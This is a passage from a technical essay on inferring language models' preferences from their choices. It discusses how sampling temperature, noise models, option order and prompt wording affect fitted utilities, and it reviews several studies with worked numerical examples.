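Hotel c is the most common answer, but at temperature zero the model never recommends it. The model always opens with X, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then always recommends a, because 0.55 is more than 0.45.

The order changes well before the temperature reaches zero:

| Temperature | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 26% | 45% |
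| 1 | 33% | 27% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Hotel a overtakes hotel c when the temperature falls below about 0.72. A researcher who fitted the Luce model at temperature 1 would infer a utility for c that is 0.19 higher than a's, while one who fitted it at temperature 0.5 would infer a utility for a that is 0.30 higher than c's. If the one-token rule still held, the second researcher would have found c ahead by 0.38.

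The rule fails because the sampler adjusts each step separately. At temperature 0.5, it squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them to add up to 1. After X, the squares are 0.3025 and 0.2025, which add up to 0.505, so rescaling nearly doubles them. After Y, the only continuation has probability 1, which squaring leaves unchanged. Rescaling at this step therefore boosts the answers that follow X but not c. In general, lowering the temperature token by token favours openings with several likely continuations, because the sampler adjusts the opening's probability without accounting for how it is later divided among them.

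One could instead sharpen the distribution over whole answers, by squaring 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40 and rescaling once. This gives 32% for a, 21% for b and 47% for c. Hotel c remains the most likely answer, and the log-odds between each pair of hotels double, as in the one-token case. Sharpening further would eventually give c every time. An ordinary sampler can't do this, because it would need the total probability of each final answer before choosing the first token. A researcher can approximate the result by running the model many times at temperature 1, counting the answers and sharpening the counts.

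Sharpening whole texts is different again. Suppose the model's remark about price comes in four equally likely versions, each with a probability of 0.1 and each followed by c. Hotel c still has a total probability of 0.40, but the most likely single text now opens with X and ends with a, with a probability of 0.33. Raising every text's probability to a high power and rescaling would therefore favour a.

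Reversals also happen with only two options. Suppose a model starts its response with X 60% of the time and then picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The rest of the time it starts with Y and always picks B. At temperature 1 it picks B 64% of the time, but at temperature zero it always picks A. One-token answers can also reverse if several tokens count as the same answer. If "A" and "a" each have a probability of 0.3 and "B" has 0.4, the model answers A 60% of the time at temperature 1 but always answers B at temperature zero.

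### What happens in experiments?

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini at temperatures other than their usual setting of 1. The fitted mean utilities correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. The number of samples per question made more difference, at least for GPT-4o.

Their prompt asks for a single letter, so the one-token rule should apply approximately, and the high correlations are consistent with it. The correlations can't confirm the rule's prediction about scale, because multiplying all the utilities by 2 leaves a correlation unchanged. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the typical error in predicting one set of utilities from the other is about 14% of their standard deviation, so two outcomes whose utilities differ by less than this could easily swap ranks.

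*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared temperatures in a setting where the scale should cancel out. The researchers told language models to choose hotel rooms for a user. The rooms differed in price and six other features, including the view, access to a club and whether the user could cancel. The researchers split all 480 possible rooms into 240 pairs, asked for a one-letter answer to each, and fitted a Luce model in which utility is a weighted sum of the features.

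They then converted each weight into willingness to pay, in Hong Kong dollars. If access to the club adds 2 units of utility and every extra HK$100 on the price takes away 0.25, the model will pay up to HK$800 for the club. If a higher temperature halves both numbers, the model's willingness to pay is still HK$800.

Reusens and colleagues ran their main experiments at temperature zero. For comparison, they also ran each set of questions ten times at temperature 0.7, with the rooms in both orders. They report broadly similar values at the two temperatures. Estimates from individual runs at 0.7 varied most for Llama 3.3 70B and least for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-4o was also fairly stable.

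Temperature mattered less here than the description of the rooms. At temperature zero, a more flattering description of the harbour view almost doubled Gemini's willingness to pay for it and more than quadrupled the other two models'. Swapping the order of the rooms cut the estimate for Llama from HK$511 to HK$193.

The result may not extend to all models. The researchers left out four smaller models because the Luce model fitted their choices badly, for instance when a model favoured whichever room came first or seemed to prefer higher prices. They also left out OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which doesn't accept a temperature of zero.

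A Luce fit can give finite utilities even when the model has no sampling noise. Reusens and colleagues explain that at temperature zero, the random term stands for unexplained variation between questions. Their formula predicts some choices wrongly, and the fit treats those errors as noise. When the researchers described the user as a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini picked the cheaper room every time. Price then predicted every choice, so no finite weights fitted best, and the researchers couldn't estimate a willingness to pay.

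### When the fitted scale itself is the result

The scale of utility drops out of the calculation in the hotel experiment, but Helzner (2026) set out to measure it in *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed*. Helzner published the work on a personal website and describes the experiments as pilots. The scale is represented by a sensitivity parameter, α, which multiplies the expected utilities in a softmax. A high α means the model nearly always picks the option with the highest fitted expected utility.

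In the first experiment, GPT-4o decided which of several insurance claims to forward for investigation. It wrote a short assessment of each claim and then used these assessments to choose. Helzner collected 300 choices at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1.5, showing every problem in three orders. A separate program turned the assessments into numbers, and a statistical model used these to estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, their utilities and α.

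GPT-4o's α was highest at temperature 0 and lowest at 1.5, and the estimated probability of an overall downward trend was about 99%. The α values at 0.3 and 0.7 were almost indistinguishable. Helzner then repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose temperature can't go above 1. At temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the estimates of α were 74, 55, 77, 74 and 57. The probability of a downward trend was only 56%, although the statistical model fitted Claude's choices adequately.

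Several technical reports on this project share the main title *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (SEU stands for subjective expected utility, which uses the agent's own probabilities). In the one on gambles, which Helzner published in 2026, GPT-4o chose between bets on the colour of balls drawn from urns, some with an unknown mix of colours. The estimates of α again fell:

| Temperature | Estimate of α | 90% credible interval |
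|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 74 to 167 |
| 0.3 | 107 | 73 to 164 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 65 to 155 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 57 to 126 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 36 to 80 |

Helzner concludes that the effect depends mainly on the language model, because GPT-4o shows it on both tasks and Claude doesn't show it clearly on either. The gambles support this less than they seem to, since the two models look different there mainly because GPT-4o also ran at a temperature of 1.5, which is above Claude's maximum. Over the full range of temperatures, the probability of a downward trend is 98% for GPT-4o and 77% for Claude. When Helzner drops the 1.5 setting, GPT-4o's figure also falls to 77%.

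The estimates also fall much less than the one-token rule predicts. If α measured only the effect of the sampler, it would be proportional to 1/T, so it would shrink fivefold as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.5, but the estimate only roughly halves. At temperature zero, α would be infinite, but the estimate is barely higher than at 0.3.

Misfit probably explains much of this, as it does in the hotel experiment. The fitted expected utilities don't predict every choice even when the sampler is deterministic, so there is some apparent noise at every temperature. If this noise and the sampler's noise are independent, their variances add. A simple calculation that matches the estimates at temperatures 0 and 1.5 then gives about 103, 83 and 69 at the three temperatures in between. These values are somewhat lower than the estimates but well inside the credible intervals. On this account, temperature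 matters little until the sampler's noise is about as large as the misfit.

GPT-4o wrote the assessments at the temperature under study, so a higher temperature could affect the assessments, the final choice or both, as the report on the insurance experiment acknowledges. Another report in the series reduces this problem by adding choices between options whose probabilities are stated in numbers. In these choices too, GPT-4o's sensitivity to expected utility fell as temperature rose. These choices provide new evidence about GPT-4o, but the analysis combines them with the original insurance choices, so it isn't a fully separate replication.

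Helzner suggests that Claude's developer may implement temperature differently, or that Claude's training may keep its choices stable while the wording around them varies. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Claude's estimates are also too uncertain to rule out a decline as steep as GPT-4o's.

### Which temperature shows the preference?

One view is that a model's behaviour at temperature zero is its preference and that the sampler adds noise at higher settings. Reusens and colleagues take a similar approach when they use temperature zero "to uncover the learned WTP values" (willingness to pay). Helzner's insurance report suggests a similar reading, in which training approximates the standard of maximising expected utility and temperature controls how noisily the model meets that standard. This view is attractive because the user, rather than the network, chooses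 the temperature, and a network that gives option A the higher logit does so at every setting.

The opposing view is that the model has learned the whole distribution. In its initial training, a language model learns to predict the next token of real text, and it does best by matching how often each continuation occurs. If similar texts continue with A 73% of the time, the best prediction for A is 73%. At temperature zero, the model would choose A every time, just as it would if A had a probability of 99%. Only temperature 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, which is a reason to use it. Mazeika and colleagues give a milder version of this reason, calling temperature 1 the default for language modelling.

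However, a network's learned distribution isn't necessarily a preference. A 73% probability of A may reflect what different writers tend to say, and the prediction task doesn't require the network to favour A. Chatbots also go through further training that rewards some answers over others, which can change the probabilities a great deal. Some methods for this further training also reward randomness, with a weight that works like a temperature, so the spread of answers would be part of what the training aims for.

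For one-token answers, the same option ranks first under both views, provided the logits have no exact tie and the researcher doesn't pool different prompts. The views differ on whether the less frequent choices are mistakes and whether the frequencies measure anything. Most practical results, such as willingness to pay or risk aversion, should be the same either way.

The hotel example with the opening remark is harder for the first view to explain. Suppose the model names the hotel first and explains afterwards, with the same overall probabilities of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40. Greedy choice now gives c instead of a, although at temperature 1 the model recommends each hotel as often as before. A preference that depends on the order of the explanation and the answer doesn't look much like a ranking of hotels.

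The second view avoids this problem by counting final answers, but its defenders have to explain why temperature 1 should determine which option the model prefers, since option a overtakes option c at 0.72. The appeal to prediction is reasonable for a network that has only learned to imitate text, but weaker for one that has since been trained heavily on rewards. If a model reasons before it answers, a researcher therefore has better grounds for ascribing a preference when the same option comes out ahead at every temperature people actually use.

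## What must be assumed to separate noise from preference?

When a language model picks A over B 73% of the time, the Luce model assigns A a utility 1 higher than B's and treats the other 27% of choices as noise. This interpretation assumes that the utilities stay the same from one query to the next, that the noise is symmetric, that its size doesn't depend on the options, and that the effects of wording and option order count as noise. A single choice frequency is not enough to test any of these assumptions.

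### Do the utilities stay the same?

Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time. If its utilities can change with the question, the Luce model fits these choices perfectly, with a utility gap of 1.39 in favour of the option picked more often each time. If its utilities are fixed, the model cannot fit the choices, because the three gaps must add up to zero around the cycle and here they add up to 4.16.

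The assumption is restrictive because a Luce model of 500 outcomes has only 499 adjustable utility gaps with which to fit 124,750 pairwise choice frequencies. If every pair could have its own gap, no set of pairwise frequencies could be evidence against the model.

A network's weights don't change between queries, but the text around the options does. Mazeika and colleagues therefore repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages and with changes to the spelling and punctuation, the phrasing or the option labels. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these versions. The researchers also placed the questions inside long records of software engineering work, and the mean utilities of seven sampled outcomes changed little as the records grew longer.

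But a high correlation is compatible with large changes in scale, and these variations did not change what the options meant. A critic reran the comparisons of lives saved in different groups, stating in each option that the people in the other option would die. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The original prompt asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. The model could read this as asking which piece of news is more welcome, and news that somebody was cured of an illness also reveals that somebody had it.

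The paper's defenders reply that the longer prompt describes different states of the world, so it need not produce the same utilities. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it narrows the original claim, because the "exchange rate" between lives then depends on how the outcomes are described.

### Is the noise symmetric?

Suppose A's utility exceeds B's by 1 in 60% of draws and falls short by 2 in the other 40%. The agent picks A 60% of the time, but the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so B has the higher mean utility. If the draws are imperfect readings of fixed utilities, with errors that average zero, the agent prefers B even though it usually picks A.

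If the −2 were −1.5, the two options would tie, and if it were −1, A would be better. The choice frequencies are the same in all three cases. Even a more lopsided frequency doesn't show which option is better on average. If A leads by 1 in 99% of draws and trails by 100 in the remaining 1%, it trails by 0.01 on average.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out in *Time Will Tell* that without an assumption about the distribution of the noise, one cannot tell from choice frequencies which option has the higher mean utility. They show that response times can help, because people tend to choose faster when one option seems much better than the other. Suppose a larger utility gap at the moment of choice always means a faster choice. Then A's mean utility is at least as high as B's if, for every possible deadline, the agent has picked A within that time at least as often as B.

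Each deadline corresponds to a size of gap between A and B. If the condition holds, for every size, A leads by that much or more at least as often as B does. Summed over all sizes, A's leads therefore total at least as much as B's.

In the example, let a gap of 2 produce a choice after one second and a gap of 1 after two seconds. In 100 choices, the agent picks B 40 times, each after one second, and A 60 times, each after two. A is behind after one second and B is behind after two, so neither meets the condition and the method gives no verdict. This is a useful warning that the majority choice may be misleading, but it doesn't identify B as the better option, because the condition on its own can only confirm a majority choice or be inconclusive.

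Response times are less promising for networks. A standard language model performs the same operations for every token, however close the logits are, so the time it takes to produce a one-letter answer cannot be used to measure the gap between them. The length of its written reasoning might work instead, but only if closer decisions reliably produce longer reasoning.

The symmetry assumption is safe for the sampler's own noise, because the difference between two independent Gumbel terms of equal scale is symmetric around zero. It may not hold for variation between prompts. Suppose A's logit is 1 higher than B's under 60% of wordings and 2 lower under the rest. At temperature zero, A gets 60% of the pooled answers. At temperature 1, the model picks A 73% of the time under the first set of wordings and 12% under the second, or 49% overall, so the majority choice changes to B even though the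 logits are the same. This happens because greedy choice counts only how many wordings favour each option, while sampling also gives some weight to how strongly they favour it.

### Does the size of the noise depend on the options?

Choice frequencies depend on the size of the utility gap relative to the noise. If the amount of noise can differ freely from pair to pair, the frequencies show at most which option is better, not by how much. Researchers therefore usually assume the noise is the same for every pair. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that this assumption can produce badly wrong estimates of risk aversion.

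For example, suppose an agent chooses between $100 for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of $300 and a 50% chance of nothing. A common utility function for such problems is

u(x) = (1 − exp(−rx)) / r,

where x is the payoff in hundreds of dollars and a higher r means more risk aversion. The researcher adds Gumbel noise to the expected utilities, scaled so that the log-odds of a choice are ten times the gap in expected utility.

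| r | Certain amount the agent values as much as the gamble | Expected utility of the gamble minus that of $100 | Probability of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $139 | 0.344 | 97% |
| 0.5 | $98 | −0.010 | 47% |
| 1.5 | $45 | −0.188 | 13% |
| 5 | $14 | −0.099 | 27% |
| 10 | $7 | −0.050 | 38% |

The agent in the last row values the gamble at only $7, but it picks the gamble over $100 almost three times as often as the agent that values it at $45. All the utilities lie between 0 and 1/r, so raising r brings them closer together while the noise stays the same size. When r is high enough, the agent picks each option about half the time. A researcher who observes the gamble chosen 27% of the time can't tell whether r is 5 or about 0.72.

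Rescaling the utilities by removing the division by r only moves the problem to agents who barely mind risk, because their utility gaps shrink towards zero. With the same noise, an agent with an r of 0.01 would choose the gamble 51% of the time, and a more risk-averse one with an r of 0.2 would choose it 61% of the time.

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend making r itself random. For each choice, the agent draws a level of risk aversion, r, and then maximises expected utility without error. In this example, it takes the gamble whenever r is below about 0.48, so shifting the whole distribution of r upwards can never make it gamble more often.

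Buchanan and Foster's formula for portfolios avoids the squeezing, because their V = μ − βR is linear in β. But comparing models raises a related problem, because the scale κ differs so much between them. By their estimates, the smaller Llama model is more risk-averse than GPT-4o, with a β of about 0.009 against 0.007. Yet if offered a choice between a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% and a riskier one with 14% and 40%, Llama would pick the riskier one 47% of the time and GPT-4o only 35%. Llama's κ is about a tenth of GPT-4o's, so its choices are closer to chance, and ranking the two models by how often they take the risk would wrongly make Llama seem less risk-averse.

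### Does always picking the first option mean indifference?

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues defend treating a model as indifferent if it answers "A" in both orders of the two options. They argue that a model with no preference, when forced to reply with a letter, may express indifference by always giving the same one.

In their main example, GPT-4o chooses between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, and answers "A" in both orders. When the sum is $10,000, it picks the money in both orders, and when the sum is $1,000, it picks the car in both. In comparisons without a clear winner, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly towards "B". Across many models, utilities fitted to the pooled answers predicted held-out choices better than utilities fitted without pooling.

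These results show that the letter matters most when the contents are close in value. A simple preference for one letter would produce the same pattern, because the letter's bonus outweighs the difference in value only when that difference is small. Pooling would also improve the predictions if there were such a preference, since it gives each option the preferred letter equally often.

A small bonus can separate the two explanations, as it did for ties in general. Suppose GPT-4o also answers "A" in both orders when the sum is $4,000. If "A" expresses indifference, then the car is worth exactly $3,000 and also exactly $4,000, although the model would presumably take $4,000 over $3,000 every time. The model must therefore be answering "A" in both orders even when the car and the sum differ in value. That pattern would suggest only that the difference is small compared with the label effect,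 not that the options are equal, and recording it as 50/50 would discard any preference the model had.

Critics of the paper point out that in some comparisons the order of the options affects the answer more than their contents do, and they suspect that the experiment measures something other than preferences. One reply is that order is just another contributor to the variance in the Thurstone model. This stretches the model. Thurstone's noise is a fresh random draw for each option, whereas a position effect can push in the same direction every time, and the experimenter knows which option it favours. It would be more natural to include it in the formula, as a bonus b for the option listed first. If x comes first and y second,

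ln(odds of choosing x) = u(x) − u(y) + b.

The researcher can then estimate b together with the utilities. One critic suggested also calculating how many dollars or lives a favourable position is worth to a model.

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes position in a formula of this kind. Five models chose between pairs of numbers, baby names and fictional city names at temperature 1, with fifty wordings of the question and each pair shown in both orders. One constant b for each model would not have been enough, since GPT-5 Mini picked the first-listed option 51% of the time with baby names but 39% with cities.

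Their figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 give some support to Mazeika and colleagues. Haiku picked the first-listed baby name 82% of the time. When it chose the same name in both orders, that name was listed first once and second once, so the surplus of 82% over 18% must come from pairs where it picked the first-listed name both times. Its choice therefore changed with the order in at least 64% of pairs. In 65% of its choices, Haiku picked the name that was more popular among babies in 2020. In pairs where its choice changed with the order, it picked the more popular name exactly half the time. To reach 65% overall, it must have picked the more popular name at least nine times out of ten when it chose the same name in both orders. A strong position effect can hide a very regular preference, though this doesn't mean that Haiku ranked the two names equally in the other pairs.

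### When does wording count as noise?

Two recent studies try to measure how much of the variation comes from wording. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, published in August 2026, twelve models answered ten questions from international surveys about matters such as happiness, trust and abortion. For each model and question, the study measures the standard deviation of the answers across random seeds, σ(seed), and across wordings, σ(prompt). It compares these with σ(culture), the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question:

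noise-to-signal ratio = (σ(seed) + σ(prompt)) / σ(culture).

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that gave usable answers, meaning the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. The median ratio was 0.87 and the highest was 5.56. GPT-4o was above 1 on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o mini on only two, although the researchers tested both in the same way. Three further combinations had no ratio because the model refused to answer, and the researchers excluded them so that refusals wouldn't be counted as perfect stability.

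Adding the two standard deviations overstates the noise if the seed and the wording act independently. If each is 0.6 times the spread between models, the ratio is 1.2, but the combined standard deviation is only √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85 times the spread. Some of the 49 combinations might therefore pass a less severe test. But the study underestimates seed noise for commercial models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it records none, because the interface doesn't let users set a seed. The spread between models, which is the ratio's denominator, also depends on which models took part. If all twelve barely differed, even a little noise would give a high ratio.

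Every version of the prompt in this study includes an instruction to answer as a human being. The versions describe that person in ten ways and use a neutral, friendly or combative tone, so they are more than paraphrases. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one in 25 of the 29 other versions. This variation is a defect of the measurement if the aim is to learn how an average person would answer. Averaging over the versions wouldn't reveal the model's own preferences, because all of them are about how a human being would answer.

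Blumer and colleagues started with the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model paraphrase it until they had fifty wordings. Depending on the model and the kind of item, the wording accounted for about 1% to 20% of the variance in outcomes and the particular pair of items for about 3% to 42%. They label the rest, which was more than half in every case, as sampling or residual noise. But each model was given every combination of pair, order and wording only once, so the rest also includes any tendency of a particular wording to favour a particular item. Separating that tendency from sampling noise would require repeated answers to the same prompt.

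One of the fifty wordings was "Regarding these two names, which one would you put first?" Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name that comes first in the alphabet, which is a sensible answer to a question about sorting. A researcher who averaged its answers to this wording with its answers to the other 49 would treat a correct answer to a different question as an error.

Other effects of wording have no such explanation. Prompts phrased as commands seemed to favour the first-listed option more than ordinary questions did. These effects were also systematic, in that a wording that favoured the first-listed option among names was likely to do so among cities.

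Averaging over wordings is reasonable if they all have the same meaning and their effects roughly cancel. The result still depends on which wordings the researcher includes. In the earlier example, A's logit lead was +1 under 60% of wordings and −2 under 40%. If the researcher added enough wordings of the second kind, the model would choose B more than half the time at every temperature.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

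In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that, in general, neither more data nor a preference for simple explanations can separate noise from preference without further assumptions. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a goal, represented as a reward function, and a planner, the procedure that turns the goal into actions. If the planner can be any procedure, every goal is compatible with every pattern of behaviour.

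For an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time, the possible explanations include:

| Utility of A minus utility of B | Decision procedure |
|---|---|
| 1 | Softmax at temperature 1 |
| 2 | Softmax at temperature 2 |
| −1 | Softmax at temperature 1 with the signs of the utilities reversed, so that worse options get higher probabilities |
| 0 | Pick A 73% of the time, whatever the utilities are |

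All four make identical predictions for this choice, and one can extend each to every other choice the agent makes. More observations of the same agent therefore cannot distinguish them.

We can't reject the last two explanations for being too complex, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a goal and a planner. Running the planner on the goal reproduces the behaviour, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Three explanations come very close to this minimum: one with no goal and a planner that simply reproduces the behaviour, one in which a perfectly rational agent has the goal of doing exactly what it does, and one in which a perfectly irrational agent has the opposite goal.

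A realistic explanation of a person would specify what they want and which of their actions are mistakes. The behaviour doesn't contain this information, so a program that includes it is probably longer than one that only reproduces the behaviour. Simplicity is therefore no reason to choose the realistic explanation, and may even count against it.

Researchers can read part of a network's planner directly, which they can't do with a person. If the sampler's code applies a softmax at temperature 1, that is a good reason to prefer the first row of the table to the second. But the sampler is only the last step. If a logit gap of 1 consists of 0.5 for the contents of A and 0.5 for its label, the code doesn't show whether the agent wants the label or is biased towards it.

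The result means that anyone who prefers one of the four explanations relies on an assumption about what counts as a goal or a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. It doesn't make all four explanations equally good. One such assumption is that agents don't systematically choose what they like least, and hardly anyone would object to it. Another is that nobody cares about the order of the options, which also seems reasonable for most questions but would be wrong for a question about which speaker should go first.

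### Is there a rational agent behind the errors?

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who try to remove the effects of psychological error from people's inconsistent choices and treat what remains as their true preferences. They argue that these economists model a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, but seldom explain what mental process would produce the inner agent's consistent preferences.

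Infante and colleagues give the example of a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They see no reason to expect, as is usually assumed, that the customer would choose the same thing every time if given full information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. Even then, the customer might feel more like eating cake when the cake is in front. If so, the customer has made no error of reasoning, and there is no hidden ranking of cake and fruit to recover.

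Option order poses a problem similar to the cafeteria's. A researcher who averages over both orders assumes that the network has a ranking that doesn't depend on order, and that the order then distorts it. But in an ordinary prompt, the network computes its logits from text in which the options already have an order, so it may never compare them independently of that order.

In experiments by Mazeika and colleagues, the larger models' activations for single outcomes predicted their choices. This is some evidence that those models have a ranking that doesn't depend on the order in which options are presented, but it doesn't show that the ranking settles close cases, which are the ones where order matters.

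The objection is also weaker for some kinds of noise than for others. When a rounding error on a busy server changes an answer, engineers can identify the fault, remove it and see what the network does without it, so nobody needs to imagine an inner agent. They can't remove option order in the same way, because no version of the prompt can put both options first.

### Measuring inconsistency without a noise model

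A researcher can avoid many of these assumptions by measuring only how far the choices are from being consistent. Blumer and colleagues find the ranking that agrees with as many of a model's answers as possible, then calculate the share of answers that contradict it. They applied this method to an older set of comparisons that covered every pair in both orders. Using the majority answer across the fifty wordings for each comparison, they found that 7% of these answers contradicted the ranking for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers.

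For single wordings, the share for numbers ranged from 0.2% to about a third. The wording that asked which number to put first was the most consistent, and "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" was among the least consistent. A model can be almost perfectly consistent by following a sorting rule that has little to do with preference.

Under this measure, a model that always picks the first-listed option gets the worst possible score, because exactly half of its answers contradict any given ranking. Mazeika and colleagues would call the same model indifferent, and an indifferent agent is perfectly consistent.

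*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) allows for ties with a threshold, λ, between 0 and 1. An option counts as chosen from a menu if its choice probability is at least λ times that of the most popular option. For each value of λ, the paper checks whether some preference relation, possibly an incomplete one, could produce the resulting choices. Its index rates an agent as more rational when more values of λ pass this test.

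Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. The less popular option in each pair is two-thirds as likely to be chosen as the other. If λ is at most two-thirds, both options count as chosen from every pair, so the agent could be indifferent between all three. If λ is higher, only the more popular option counts as chosen, so the choices form a cycle and fail. With 80% in place of 60%, the choices pass only if λ is at most one quarter, so the stronger cycle counts as less rational. A Luce model passes at every value of λ.

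This method requires no assumption about where the randomness comes from, but it does require one about what an even split means. Ok and Tserenjigmid's index rates an agent that picks every option equally often as perfectly rational, because the agent could be indifferent between them all. They point out that an earlier measure, which Apesteguia and Ballester proposed in 2015, does not allow for indifference and ranks the same agent as the least rational of all.

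The index also gives a surprising result for an agent that follows a ranking but sometimes picks at random. As random picks become more frequent, the agent's measured rationality first falls and then, beyond a certain point, rises again. Ok and Tserenjigmid defend this result by arguing that there is no reason to call something a mistake if it happens most of the time.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing language models with indices that economists developed for consumers. The researcher gives the model a budget and a list of prices, has it decide what to buy, and repeats this with different prices. Suppose the model has $10 each time. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8 and had $2 left for more fruit. If the model always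 prefers more fruit, the first purchase shows that it prefers the first basket and the second purchase shows the opposite.

The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such contradictions are. The researcher counts a basket as affordable only if it costs no more than a certain fraction of the budget, and the index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.8, because at that fraction the $8 baskets no longer count as cheaper alternatives. An index of 1 normally means that some utility function fits all the choices. Andrews notes that the index can also be 1 despite a contradiction if a rejected basket costs exactly the budget, and shows that drawing the prices at random avoids this. Similar indices exist for expected utility, and others measure how much money a trader could extract from the contradictions.

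Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues found average indices above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, but adds that it involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, so a harder test might reveal more contradictions. Even with a perfect score, many utility functions would fit the same choices, so a researcher could infer that some consistent goal could explain them but couldn't identify the model's preferences.

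Andrews also penalises a model for giving contradictory answers to two descriptions of the same problem, whereas some researchers average out the effects of wording. Penalising the contradiction avoids having to guess which answer reflects the real preference, but it assumes that the two descriptions pose the same problem.

Interpreting these indices still requires a noise model if the answers are sampled. A Luce agent with fixed utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for three options, asked about each pair once, gives answers that form a cycle about 13% of the time, roughly half the rate for random answers. A researcher therefore can't tell whether a 13% rate is high without knowing how much of it sampling alone would produce. For one-letter answers, asking at temperature zero or comparing the logits directly removes the effect of sampling.

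## Does one noisy ranking explain the choices, or are there several?

Choices can contain no cycles and still not fit one ranking with the same noise on every option. Suppose a language model picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The majority choices follow the ranking A, B, C, but no Luce model can produce all three frequencies, because the utility gaps implied by the first two would put the rate for A over C at 86%.

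Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) report in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that language models often choose inconsistently in this way. They argue that the models' answers reflect several rankings.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

The 70% also violates a more general condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, the rate at which A beats C must be at least the higher of those two rates, which here is 80%.

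Any model that gives each option one fixed score, and adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score, must satisfy this condition. The probability of picking one option over another then depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the gap is zero and never falls as the gap grows. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A's score is at least as high as B's, and B's is at least as high as C's. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. A must therefore beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. This holds for any shape of noise, so it covers both the Luce model and Thurstone's Case V.

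People often violate the condition. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, describes a 1969 experiment in which prison inmates judged which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates correctly picked the larger one 85% of the time when the smaller one had a similar shape, but only 67% when the shapes differed. They split 50/50 between the two smaller rectangles, so the condition requires at least 85% in both cases. The inmates probably just found rectangles of different shapes harder to compare, and it would be odd to conclude that they had several rankings of area.

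### Seven models and four sets of questions

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on all 1,225 pairs from each of four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. The last set comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's answers to such dilemmas. The researchers presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled several answers to each version at the model's default temperature.

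To measure violations, they ranked the items by their average win rate against all the others, known as the Borda count. For every three items, they calculated how far the top item's win rate over the bottom one fell short of the larger of the other two win rates. In the example with 60%, 80% and 70%, the shortfall is 10 percentage points. Their statistic is the average shortfall over all triples, counting triples with no shortfall as zero.

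Sampling error alone makes this average positive, because it includes accidental shortfalls but not accidental surpluses. To estimate how large the average would be if the condition held, the researchers fitted a curve in which the probability of winning depends only on the gap between two Borda counts and never falls as the gap grows. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 data sets, each with as many answers as the real one. The real average was significantly higher than the simulated ones for nearly all combinations of model and question set.

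The simulation only approximates the class of models it represents, because Borda counts are an imperfect substitute for scores. A large gap between two items' scores barely affects their Borda counts if both items beat nearly everything else, but the same gap affects them a lot in the middle of the ranking. This might distort a borderline result, but it is unlikely to explain large violations.

The researchers then repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. In all 27 pairs of model and question set that they list, the average shortfall exceeded the simulated one under all eight conditions. The excess varied greatly, with a median of 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically detectable but negligible.

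Holding the wording fixed rules out the possibility that the violations come only from mixing different wordings. Holding the order fixed is less helpful, because it doesn't remove a preference for the first-listed option. Suppose A, B and C have fixed scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0, and the first-listed option gets a bonus of 1. If C always comes before B and B always comes before A, the Luce formula gives:

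| First-listed option | Second-listed option | Difference, including the bonus | Majority choice |
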